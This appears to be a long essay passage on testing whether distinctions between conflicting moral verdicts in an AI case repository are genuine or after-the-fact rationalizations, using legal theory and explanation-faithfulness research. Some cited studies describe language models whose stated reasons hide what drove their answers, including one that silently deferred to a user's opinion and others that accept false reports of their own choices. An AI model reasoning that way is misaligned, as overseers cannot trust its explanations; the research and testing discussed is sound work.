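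Psychologists call it *casuistry* when people change the importance of their criteria to suit a biased choice. In *Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, people who discriminated by age said that expertise had been very important and age only slightly important. After reading an equal-opportunity statement, they reported relying even more on expertise and less on age, but they still failed to correct for their bias. A curator who tells reviewers to ignore the patient's sex may therefore change their written reasons more than their verdicts.

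With a language model, the curator can delete the verdicts and start a new conversation. She should get its list of relevant differences between the cases in writing. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to secretly choose one of ten options, although nothing in the conversation recorded a choice. When a model later named an option, its explanation fit whichever option it had named. When the researchers had put both a choice and a reason into the conversation beforehand, the models gave that reason.

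A long list can easily defeat the test. Someone who names forty features will probably include the food, so the curator should ask for about five. The test also fails if the person making the list remembers the verdicts, as anyone who has worked on the repository for a year might. It can also count against a real difference that nobody anticipated. Few people would have listed "soup is the only food she still accepts" before meeting a patient like that.

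A prejudiced reviewer can pass a test that requires listing the relevant features in advance. A reviewer who thinks women need more protection would readily list the patient's sex. Listing features first is still only a proposal as a check on distinctions between cases. The closest experiment in law is Liu's, in which Chinese judges showed less bias when they wrote their reasons before deciding.

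### Swap the verdicts

In the second test, the curator falsely tells a new reconciler that the verdict was "refuse" for the son and "help" for the carer, and asks what separates the cases. She changes nothing else. If this reconciler explains the false verdicts as confidently as another explained the true ones, neither explanation is good evidence, because a reconciler would have given one whatever the verdicts were.

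A reconciler can use the soup to justify either pair of verdicts. Given the real ones, the reconciler can say that the assistant should refuse the carer because heat might damage the tablet. Given the swapped ones, the reconciler can say that the assistant should help her because soup hides the taste better than yoghurt. The written refusal is much harder to use both ways, since it would be hard to argue that the assistant should help the carer *because* the woman had forbidden it. A good reconciler who sees the swapped verdicts should say that they look the wrong way round.

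People often fail to notice such swaps, even when the opinions are their own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey. They then reversed the meaning of two statements with a concealed slip of paper and asked the participants to explain their ratings. Somebody who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email might find a high rating beside a statement in favour of it.

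Participants corrected 44% of the reversed statements of general principle and 50% of those about current issues. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and they often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People who reported strong moral opinions were no better at catching reversals. Participants noticed more reversals on statements they had rated more strongly, but they still missed 31% of the reversals on statements they had rated at the end of the scale.

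In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to choose the better of two AI answers, then showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants caught only 9% of 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

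Wu also falsely told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false report between 4% and 33% of the time. In this test, the models could still read their earlier reasoning. When Wu left only the bare choice in the conversation, acceptance by DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This was the largest increase and was not typical. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, and six still rejected the false report almost every time.

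A curator should start a new conversation for the swapped version, because otherwise she may test only whether the model can reread its own text. She should also avoid insisting that the verdicts are right, since the models in Wu's main comparison typically gave up their real preferences about 91% of the time when explicitly pressed to change their minds. Finally, she should attribute the verdicts to somebody else. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it appeared as the model's own, but that this bias shrank greatly when the researchers attributed the answer to another model.

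These experiments concern single opinions and choices, so nobody has yet shown how reconcilers treat two moral cases with swapped verdicts. A skilled advocate would do badly on the test, since advocates can argue either side. Failing would make the advocate's explanation weak evidence, but it would not show that the distinction is false. Testing human reconcilers also involves deceiving them, and the curator should tell them so afterwards, as Hall and colleagues did.

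### Plant pairs with no real difference

The third test uses specially constructed cases. A panel first agrees on details that don't matter, such as the patient's surname or the colour of the bowl. (The time of day would be a poor choice, because it matters for some medicines.) The curator copies a case, changes only those details, gives the copy the opposite verdict and asks a reconciler to explain the two verdicts. The right answer is that the cases have no relevant difference, and the curator counts how often the reconciler offers one anyway.

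The tester must also include pairs of cases with a real difference, since otherwise a reconciler who always answered "none" would get full marks. The instructions should allow "none" as an answer. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models reply "N/A" to their yes-or-no questions, most of the models contradicted themselves slightly less often.

The closest test comes from law. Zhang and colleagues built 30 sets of trade-secret cases for *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, in which the new case shared no factors with either of two precedents. They instructed eight models to print a fixed phrase and stop if they found no common factors. GPT-4o did so in 26 of the 30 sets, Qwen's QwQ-32B in 17, and one version of Llama 3 in one. Three models never did. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, but then claimed that there were some.

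Most of the facts in these unwanted arguments were true. Even models that never stopped rarely gave a case a factor it didn't have, and GPT-4o almost never did. A curator who only checked a distinction against the case records would miss the fault, as she would in the carer's case, where the patient really was having soup.

The models date from May 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. Their task also differs from the curator's, because they had to recognize that two cases had no relevant *similarity*. The case generator and answer program that Zhang and colleagues wrote for *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* would make it easy to build a more direct version for trade secrets.

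*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) uses a much larger set of legal questions, in which a model must pick the holding, or legal ruling, that a passage relies on. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the researchers replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, and they counted how often models cited a holding when none applied. They also weighed wrong citations against unnecessary referrals to a human. A curator should probably accept many unnecessary referrals, because each one takes somebody an hour, while a spurious distinction can affect every similar request that follows.

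It is difficult to choose irrelevant details that make the test hard enough. A reconciler that never bases a distinction on the colour of the bowl may still base one on the soup, which sounds as if it could matter. But the more relevant a detail sounds, the harder it is to get a panel to agree that it is irrelevant.

### What an offered distinction is worth

Planted pairs allow the curator to calculate how much she learns when a reconciler offers a distinction. Suppose that 40 of 100 clashes rest on a real difference and 60 do not. One reconciler offers a distinction in 95% of real pairs and 90% of planted ones. If the planted pairs are representative of the 60, it will offer a distinction in 0.95 × 40 = 38 of the real clashes and 0.90 × 60 = 54 of the others. The chance that a clash with an offered distinction rests on a real difference is then

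38 / (38 + 54) = 41%.

The curator started at 40%, so she has learned almost nothing. A more restrained reconciler, with rates of 80% and 20%, is far more useful:

| Reconciler's rates (real, planted) | Offers in the 40 real clashes | Offers in the other 60 | Chance of a real difference if it offers one | Chance if it offers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90% | 38 | 54 | 38/92 = 41% | 2/8 = 25% |
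| 80%, 20% | 32 | 12 | 32/44 = 73% | 8/56 = 14% |

The restrained reconciler misses eight real differences, while the first misses only two. The distinctions it proposes are still better evidence of a real difference, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. That ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for the first reconciler and 0.80/0.20, or 4, for the restrained one. Multiplying the starting odds of 40 to 60 by the ratio gives the new odds.

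The 73% depends on two uncertain figures. If the curator planted only 30 pairs and the reconciler offered a distinction in six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 37%, and the 73% could become anything from 85% to 59%. The starting figure of 40 is also a guess. If only 10 clashes in 100 rest on a real difference, the restrained reconciler raises the chance to 8/(8 + 18), or 31%.

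The calculation also doesn't show whether the reconciler named the *right* difference. Case A and Case B differ in a way that matters, but the reconciler might cite the soup instead. If it picks the right difference in three quarters of the real clashes where it offers one, only 24 of its 44 distinctions, or 55%, are sound.

### Predict the verdicts on cases held back

If a distinction wasn't made up just to reconcile one awkward pair of cases, it should help people predict the verdicts in other cases. To test this, the curator sets aside some decided cases before looking for distinctions, and later writes the proposed distinction as a rule. Two people who haven't seen the verdicts in those cases then try to predict them, one with the rule and one without it.

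Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a formula for the benefit:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If people get 70% of the verdicts right without the rule and 82% with it, they have gained 12 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 40%. A gain of zero means the rule didn't help, and a negative gain means it made them less accurate.

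Mayne and colleagues used the formula to test how well 18 language models explain themselves. A model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then guessed how it would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The gain also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save.

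In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the men died both times. The stated distinction between acting and not acting has a long history in philosophy and might have passed a relevance test, but it did not explain the model's choices.

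A good prediction is weaker evidence about where a reason came from. Mayne and colleagues also swapped each explanation for one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction accuracy fell only slightly, for example from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that another model's don't, but the other model's plausible guess provided most of the gain. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore treats such predictions as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

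If the woman in every held-back soup case has also left a written refusal, the soup rule and the refusal rule make the same predictions, and the test can't distinguish them. The curator needs to hold back some cases with soup but no refusal and others with a refusal but no soup, and a small repository may contain neither. She must also exclude any verdict that came from the soup rule.

Cases that are too remote are also a problem, because they can test something other than the rule. Mayne and colleagues mention a model that called a hummingbird heavier than a pea because it weighs more. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would mostly test the model's information about banknotes. Similarly, a rule about hidden tablets shouldn't fail the test just because it can't predict a verdict about forced injections.

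Researchers have tried this test on moral dilemmas, but their aim was to check models' explanations of their own choices. Chen and Zhang's accuracy figures for Case Law Grounding measure the whole method rather than any particular distinction, since their annotators gave no reasons. Even a high score wouldn't show that a distinction is free of prejudice. If a reviewer refuses whenever the patient is a woman, the patient's sex will predict those verdicts perfectly.

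### Edit out the cited feature

The last test applies when a language model gave both the verdict and the reason. The curator asks the model to judge Case B and explain its verdict. If it cites the written refusal, she deletes that from the case and asks again in a new conversation. If the model gives the same verdict, the written refusal probably didn't produce it. The curator makes the same edit in the relevance test, but there she is deciding what the verdict should be, while here she only observes what the model does.

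*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several versions of this test. In one, the model lists words as important to its answer, and researchers remove them to see whether the answer changes. In another, the model rewrites the text in a way meant to change its answer, and researchers feed it the new text to see whether the answer does change.

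The second version needs a limit on how much the model may rewrite. If a model turned Case B into a request for a soup recipe, its verdict would certainly change, but the curator would learn nothing about the written refusal. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore measures whether the edit changes the answer, how close the new text stays to the original, and how much the edited words overlap with the evidence that human annotators marked.

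*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an example in which a model judged an everyday quarrel of the sort people post on Reddit. The model answered "yes" when given only the story and "no" when the prompt also contained the user's opinion, but its reasoning never mentioned that opinion. The researchers then trained it to write reasoning from which an observer could predict its other answers. After training, it wrote out its grounds for "yes", wrote that it was deferring to the user, and answered "no". Deference is not a good way to reach a moral judgment, but a curator could now see that it had determined the answer.

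The test can make a good reason look spurious when another reason is enough to produce the same verdict. Suppose the carer is acting without her team and the woman has left a written refusal, and the model would refuse on either ground. Deleting the written refusal doesn't change the verdict, even though it was a good reason. The curator should therefore delete each feature separately and then both together. Mayne and colleagues criticize earlier tests for changing one thing at a time, because this misses how features combine.

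Careless edits also cause mistakes. If the curator deletes the written refusal but leaves a later phrase such as "against her wishes", the model can still respond to that phrase. She should also run each version several times, because a drop from nine refusals in ten before the edit to eight in ten after it may be random variation. The result applies only to the model tested, so if a person gave the original verdict, it does not show why that person reached it.

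### A late distinction can still be right

A critic could object that the written refusal justifies the verdict in Case B even if the curator cited it only to separate the cases. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the *genetic fallacy*.

The critic is right about that, and the calculation shows why the tests don't commit the fallacy. When the first reconciler offered a distinction, the chance of a real difference was 41%, not zero. If a reconciler always has a distinction ready, offering one gives the curator almost no new evidence. The claim might be true, but she has no reason yet to believe it, and she can't count the explanation's fluency as support.

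If a distinction fails a process test, the burden of proof therefore shifts to whoever wants to keep it, who must show that it passes the relevance test. The written refusal passes that test, no matter how late someone noticed it.

Passing a process test doesn't show that a distinction is sound either. The reviewer who thinks women need more protection would list the patient's sex in advance and object if somebody swapped the verdicts. The patient's sex would predict the reviewer's other verdicts, and changing it would change them. Only the planted-pairs test is likely to catch this reviewer, and only if the panel had agreed beforehand that the patient's sex was irrelevant.

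### Which judgments the tests take for granted

Another objection to relying on a panel is that some of the tests seem to require people to agree already about what matters, even though the curator is running the tests because they disagree about it.

None of these tests requires agreement about the disputed verdict. Swapping verdicts or editing out a feature requires no agreed moral judgments, because the curator only compares a reconciler's answers with one another. Planted pairs require agreement that certain details are irrelevant, and the prediction test requires some uncontested verdicts. People who disagree about the carer can still agree that the colour of the bowl is irrelevant, and that an assistant should not help somebody slip a sleeping pill to a dinner guest.

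The panel has to consider each detail in the case where it will appear. The kind of food mattered a great deal to the woman who would eat only soup, though it made no difference to the father.

The complaint is strongest where a clash involves something people dispute, such as how much a family tie should count. The panel can't plant pairs about that, so it will plant easier ones, and the test will probably understate how often the reconciler invents distinctions. Suppose the reconciler offers a distinction in 20% of the easy planted pairs but would offer one in 50% of disputed clashes that have no real difference. The chance that its distinction reflects a real difference is then 32/(32 + 30), or 52%, rather than 73%.

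## What should a curator do when no distinction holds up?

Suppose the woman in Case B had never refused in writing. The repository would then contain "help" and "refuse" for two cases with no sound distinction between them.

The curator can openly overrule one verdict, keep both verdicts and mark the conflict, send the cases back for fresh judgment, or have the system stop relying on either case. She can also invent a distinction, which will often be the most comfortable choice.

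### Why inventing a distinction is tempting

Drawing a distinction between two cases offends nobody, because it treats both the reviewer who said "help" and the reviewer who said "refuse" as right. Every verdict stays in the repository, and nobody has to tell last month's users that they got a wrong answer.

Courts face the same temptation. *Hiving Off New Legal Rules from Established Legal Rules* (Eisenberg, 2022) lists five options for a court with a binding precedent: apply it, overrule it, carve a new rule out of it, create an exception to it or distinguish it. Only overruling requires the judges to call the precedent wrong, but the last three options also let them avoid its result. Llewellyn regarded confining a precedent to its facts as disguised overruling. *A model of common law adjudication* (Panjwani, 2025) analyses an appeal court's choice between following, distinguishing and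 overruling a precedent, and uses the analysis to illustrate "stealth overruling".

Honestly distinguishing a case does not undermine the earlier decision. Mullins explains that a court has authority only over the facts before it, so a later court can rely on a new fact without challenging that authority. For example, the panel that decided Case A never considered a patient who had forbidden the use of hidden medicine. A curator who cites the soup can't use this defence, because the soup doesn't change the question the panel decided.

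### What each option costs

Overruling gives the clearest result. It surprises users when the answer changes, but afterwards they have only one answer to predict. The drawback is mostly for people already treated under the old verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, overruling in law normally changes the law for the past as well as the future. A curator can't undo a month of missed tablets, though builders who keep logs could contact the carers whom the assistant refused. If she overrules "help" instead, some sons will have hidden tablets on advice that she now considers wrong. None of this is a reason to keep a bad verdict, because refusing the next carer for the sake of consistency would give a second patient the same bad treatment.

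Overruling also does the most damage to the standing of whoever gave the verdict. That may be fair when the verdict came from a tired reviewer, but a curator who overrules a public vote only because she disagrees with it weakens the authority of every other vote in the repository. Courts usually require more than disagreement; an appeal court, for example, may have to find its earlier decision "clearly" or "plainly" wrong.

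Keeping both verdicts and marking the conflict takes the curator almost no work and doesn't damage anyone's standing. But users still can't predict which verdict will govern a request, and sons and carers get different answers for no good reason. The mark also has to change what the system does, because if it exists only in the curator's notes, the system will keep following whichever case it happens to retrieve.

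Having both cases judged again takes time and leaves the answer uncertain in the meantime. But it is easier on the original reviewers, because nobody has declared either of them wrong in advance, and it gives the people affected by their verdicts a proper review. The same new reviewers should judge both cases, in varying order and without seeing the old verdicts. The curator should also fix the number of panels beforehand, because she would be choosing the verdict herself if she kept sending the cases back until a panel agreed with her.

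The system can set both cases aside and fall back on general principles, other precedents or a human, without refusing the user. This stops a mistaken verdict from spreading, but it removes guidance on the requests that the repository covers best, and the fallback may treat the next son worse than the last one. It also discards the work of two panels, whose members may object.

For most clashes, fresh judgment seems the best first step, because it helps show which of the other options fits. If the new panel finds one verdict clearly wrong, the curator should overrule it. If the panel splits, she should mark the conflict. Declining is mainly useful in the meantime, when following the wrong verdict could seriously hurt somebody.

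### Reasoning from verdicts that conflict

Under the reason model, a curator can't leave a conflict in place, because every new decision has to leave the collection consistent, and none can if the collection is already inconsistent.

Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a repair suggested by Horty, under which a decision must add no new inconsistency to the case base. Canavotto proves that at least one decision always satisfies this rule, and that the rule never obliges a court to decide the same case both ways.

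The requirement comes down to two checks on a proposed decision and its reason:

- A precedent *defeats* the decision if it went the other way, its reason is present in the new case, and the proposed reason was present in the old one.
- A precedent *supports* the decision if it went the same way, the proposed reason includes its reason, and it had every opposing factor that the new case has.

A decision is forbidden only if some precedent defeats it and none supports it.

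Canavotto's example concerns people who move abroad and ask to change their tax residence. One man had a permanent job in the new country but lost because he had spent only a month there. A woman with the same short stay, a permanent job and a local bank account won because of the job. The two rulings conflict. Another man now applies after a one-month stay, with a permanent job abroad and a house back home. He must lose. The first ruling defeats his claim, and the second can't support it because the woman had no house back home.

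Without the written refusal, the two medication cases have the same three factors, but the patient's need and incapacity outweigh resistance to pills in Case A and are outweighed by it in Case B. Suppose the curator leaves this conflict in place and four new requests arrive, all with the same three factors and some with others as well.

| Extra factors in the new request | What the assistant may do | Why |
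|---|---|---|
| None | Help or refuse | Case A supports helping, and Case B supports refusing |
| A skin patch would work (favours "refuse") | Only refuse | Case B defeats helping, and Case A lacked this factor, so it can't support it |
| The prescriber agrees (favours "help") | Only help | Case A defeats refusing, and Case B lacked this factor, so it can't support it |
| Both | Help or refuse, if the reason includes the new factor on that side | Neither case involved the new factors |

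When a curator marks the original pair as a conflict, requests just like those two stay open, but the repository can still settle requests that lean further to one side. The soup rule makes the collection look consistent, but it is worse because the assistant must refuse the daughter with the soup. If the conflict is marked instead, the assistant is free to help her.

The checks also take little computation. With 13 factors on each side, applying the definition directly means examining 2^26, or about 67 million, pairs of reasons. With 100 precedents on each side, Canavotto's shortcut needs at most 100 + 2 × 100 = 300.

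When precedents support and defeat both possible decisions, Canavotto suggests preferring the one with fewer defeaters, provided it has at least as many supporters. This rule is risky in a repository, because ten refusals that someone made while tired one afternoon would outweigh two careful verdicts.

A larger weakness is that mistaken decisions remain binding. If "refuse" was wrong in Case B, the assistant must still refuse any similar request that has one more factor against helping and no new factor in favour, however slight the added factor is. The method lets a system keep operating despite a conflict until somebody resolves it.

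### Settling a conflict by rank or date

Legal systems settle some conflicts between decisions without judging which was better. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) formalizes a rule requiring common-law courts to follow the highest court's most recent binding decision on the point. A court first sets aside decisions that a later court has overruled, and any of its own decisions that it made *per incuriam*, meaning in ignorance of a binding precedent. A lower court may not disregard a higher court's decision on that second ground.

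In their running example, modelled on the English courts, the Supreme Court overrules its own earlier decision, which was for a plaintiff. The Court of Appeal overlooks the overruling and decides for a plaintiff, then decides a later case for a defendant. The High Court, which is below both, can't ignore the careless decision. But the Court of Appeal's other decision is more recent, so the High Court must follow that one and find for the defendant.

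The rule fails when two conflicting decisions have the same rank and are simultaneous. In this model, decisions can count as simultaneous if the courts made them in the same week, before either could read the other's reasons. Many conflicts in a repository are probably like this, since crowd workers of equal standing may rate a batch of cases at about the same time.

Date is a weak reason to prefer one case in a repository over another, even when it is available. Di Florio and colleagues argue for preferring later decisions because political, economic or social changes may affect how a court approaches a precedent, but little changes between decisions made a few days apart.

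Rank is more useful, provided the curator sets it before any rulings conflict, since setting it afterwards amounts to choosing the winner. She might decide, for example, that pharmacists outrank a public vote on whether food spoils a tablet. She should also decide in advance whether rank takes priority over date. The builders of XAI-LAW had no such order and could not settle the conflict between their two rulings on neck pain. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) shows with an example that a curator who arranges her factors in a hierarchy can still use both rank and date.

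### When both verdicts are sincere

Some clashes arise because people disagree, not because the cases differ. Suppose two cases are alike in every way that matters, and a separate, randomly chosen panel of five people decides each by majority vote. If 90% of the population would say "help" in either case, the panels will reach opposite verdicts less than 2% of the time. If only 60% would say "help", each panel has a 68% chance of a majority for helping, so the panels will disagree 2 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 43%, of the time. A clash on a divisive question is therefore weak evidence that the cases differ.

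A spurious distinction would hide the dispute. Imagine that 12 of 20 people would help both the son and the carer, because the patients need the drug. The other eight would help neither, because they think deceiving patients about medicine is always wrong. Nobody thinks the cases differ. If the curator writes that the soup distinguishes the cases, readers will believe the group agreed on a rule that none of its members holds.

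The curator can ask the same people to judge both cases. If nearly all of them give both cases the same verdict, the clash came from who happened to judge which case. The curator should also ask how sure they are. Feng and colleagues suspect that cases on which people take no firm stance make weak precedents, and they suggest an existing tool for recording raters' uncertainty. It could distinguish eight people who firmly object from eight who picked "refuse" without a strong view. Both entries should then record how the raters split and the main reason on each side.

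Someone still has to decide what the assistant does, so the curator should choose a default and call it a policy, without presenting it as the group's moral judgment. Anderson and Anderson would have machines make no decision where ethicists disagree, but if a son gets no answer about his father's tablet, the father may go without it.

### Many small distinctions

A precedent can also disappear gradually, through a series of exceptions that each look harmless. Legal theorists call this sort of drift *legal creep*. Suppose each new distinction removes a tenth of the requests that Case A still covers. After ten distinctions, Case A covers 35% (0.9^10) of the requests it began with, and after twenty it covers 12%.

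Testing the distinctions one at a time gives limited protection. In the earlier calculation, when the restrained reconciler offered a distinction, there was a 73% chance that the clash rested on a real difference. If ten such clashes are independent, the chance that all ten rest on real differences is about 4%.

Each distinction can also be used to argue for the next. If soup differs from yoghurt, perhaps porridge does too. *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023) notes that several authors think slippery slope arguments about precedent can be valid, even strong, though people often dismiss slippery slope arguments as fallacies. It also argues that precedent has its own type of slippery slope argument.

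Creep is not always bad. Mullins gives the example of common employment, an English doctrine that made a worker who injured a fellow employee liable instead of the employer. Few people would want the doctrine back, and before it was abolished, the House of Lords avoided applying it by reading earlier precedents as covering only workers engaged in the same enterprise or activity. A series of sound distinctions may likewise show that a first verdict was right only in narrow circumstances. But Mullins also cites the legal scholar Richard Re's view that reading an unambiguous precedent more narrowly partially overrules it, which needs special justification.

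A curator should therefore review distinctions together as well as one at a time. She can write out Case A and all its exceptions as a single rule, then ask people who don't know its history whether they would adopt it. If they wouldn't, she should reopen Case A or drop some of the exceptions. She might run this check whenever the exceptions cover more than half of the requests that Case A once settled, which would happen at the seventh distinction in the example. She should set the threshold in advance, which matters more than its exact value.

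### Case A and Case B without the written refusal

What the curator should do about the medication cases depends on why the reviewer refused the carer.

If the reviewer was tired and had no particular reason, the curator can easily defend overruling the flat refusal, because the care regulator allows medicine to be hidden under certain conditions. She should change Case B's verdict to "help if the care team agrees". Case A's record is incomplete, so she should change that verdict to "help once the prescriber agrees". The two verdicts then differ only in whom the person must consult, and the carer's professional duties justify that difference. She should also recheck the reviewer's other refusals from that afternoon.

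Suppose instead that the reviewer refused in Case B because nobody should deceive a patient about medicine. That objection applies equally to the son, so overruling Case B alone would settle a moral dispute in favour of whoever judged Case A. The curator should put both cases and the objection to a single panel. If the panel splits, she should mark the conflict. Until somebody resolves it, the assistant could send the son and the carer to the prescriber and explain that people disagree about hiding medicine. Waiting for the prescriber usually matters less for a blood-pressure tablet than for a drug that prevents seizures, so urgent requests would need a different default.

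### What a repository entry should include

If two cases have different verdicts because of a distinction, the entry should include the distinction's history as well as the case and its verdict. This recommendation draws on the evidence on precedent, judges and language models, but nobody appears to have tested it. Here is an invented entry for the original Case B, in which the woman did leave a written refusal.

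| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the distinction | The curator, without a language model |
| When | 3 March, four months after the verdicts and with both in view |
| The distinction as a rule | Don't help to hide medicine from a patient who forbade it while able to decide |
| Tests passed | Removing the refusal changes the verdict in Case B, and adding one changes it in Case A; earlier instructions also matter in unrelated cases |
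| Tests failed or not run | Nobody listed the relevant features before seeing the verdicts; nobody tried swapping the verdicts |
| Alternatives rejected | Soup (yoghurt raises the same concern); the patient's sex (no bearing on deception); the carer's pay (supports consulting the team, not refusing); overruling Case B (the written refusal justifies it) |
| Verdicts that depend on it | "Refuse" for the carer of the man who forbade hidden medicine |
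| What would reopen it | Evidence that the father in Case A signed a similar statement |

The date shows whether the distinction was proposed before or after the verdicts were seen, and the rejected alternatives give later readers some idea of how long the curator searched. If a curator drops the distinction, the list of dependent verdicts shows which ones to recheck. If a language model proposed the distinction, the entry should include the model's version and the exact prompt.

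Software should fill in the dates and test results wherever it can, because a curator who rationalizes a distinction can also rationalize what she records about it. The repository should also include failed distinctions, so that curators can find out whether others have already tried and abandoned a distinction before they try it again.
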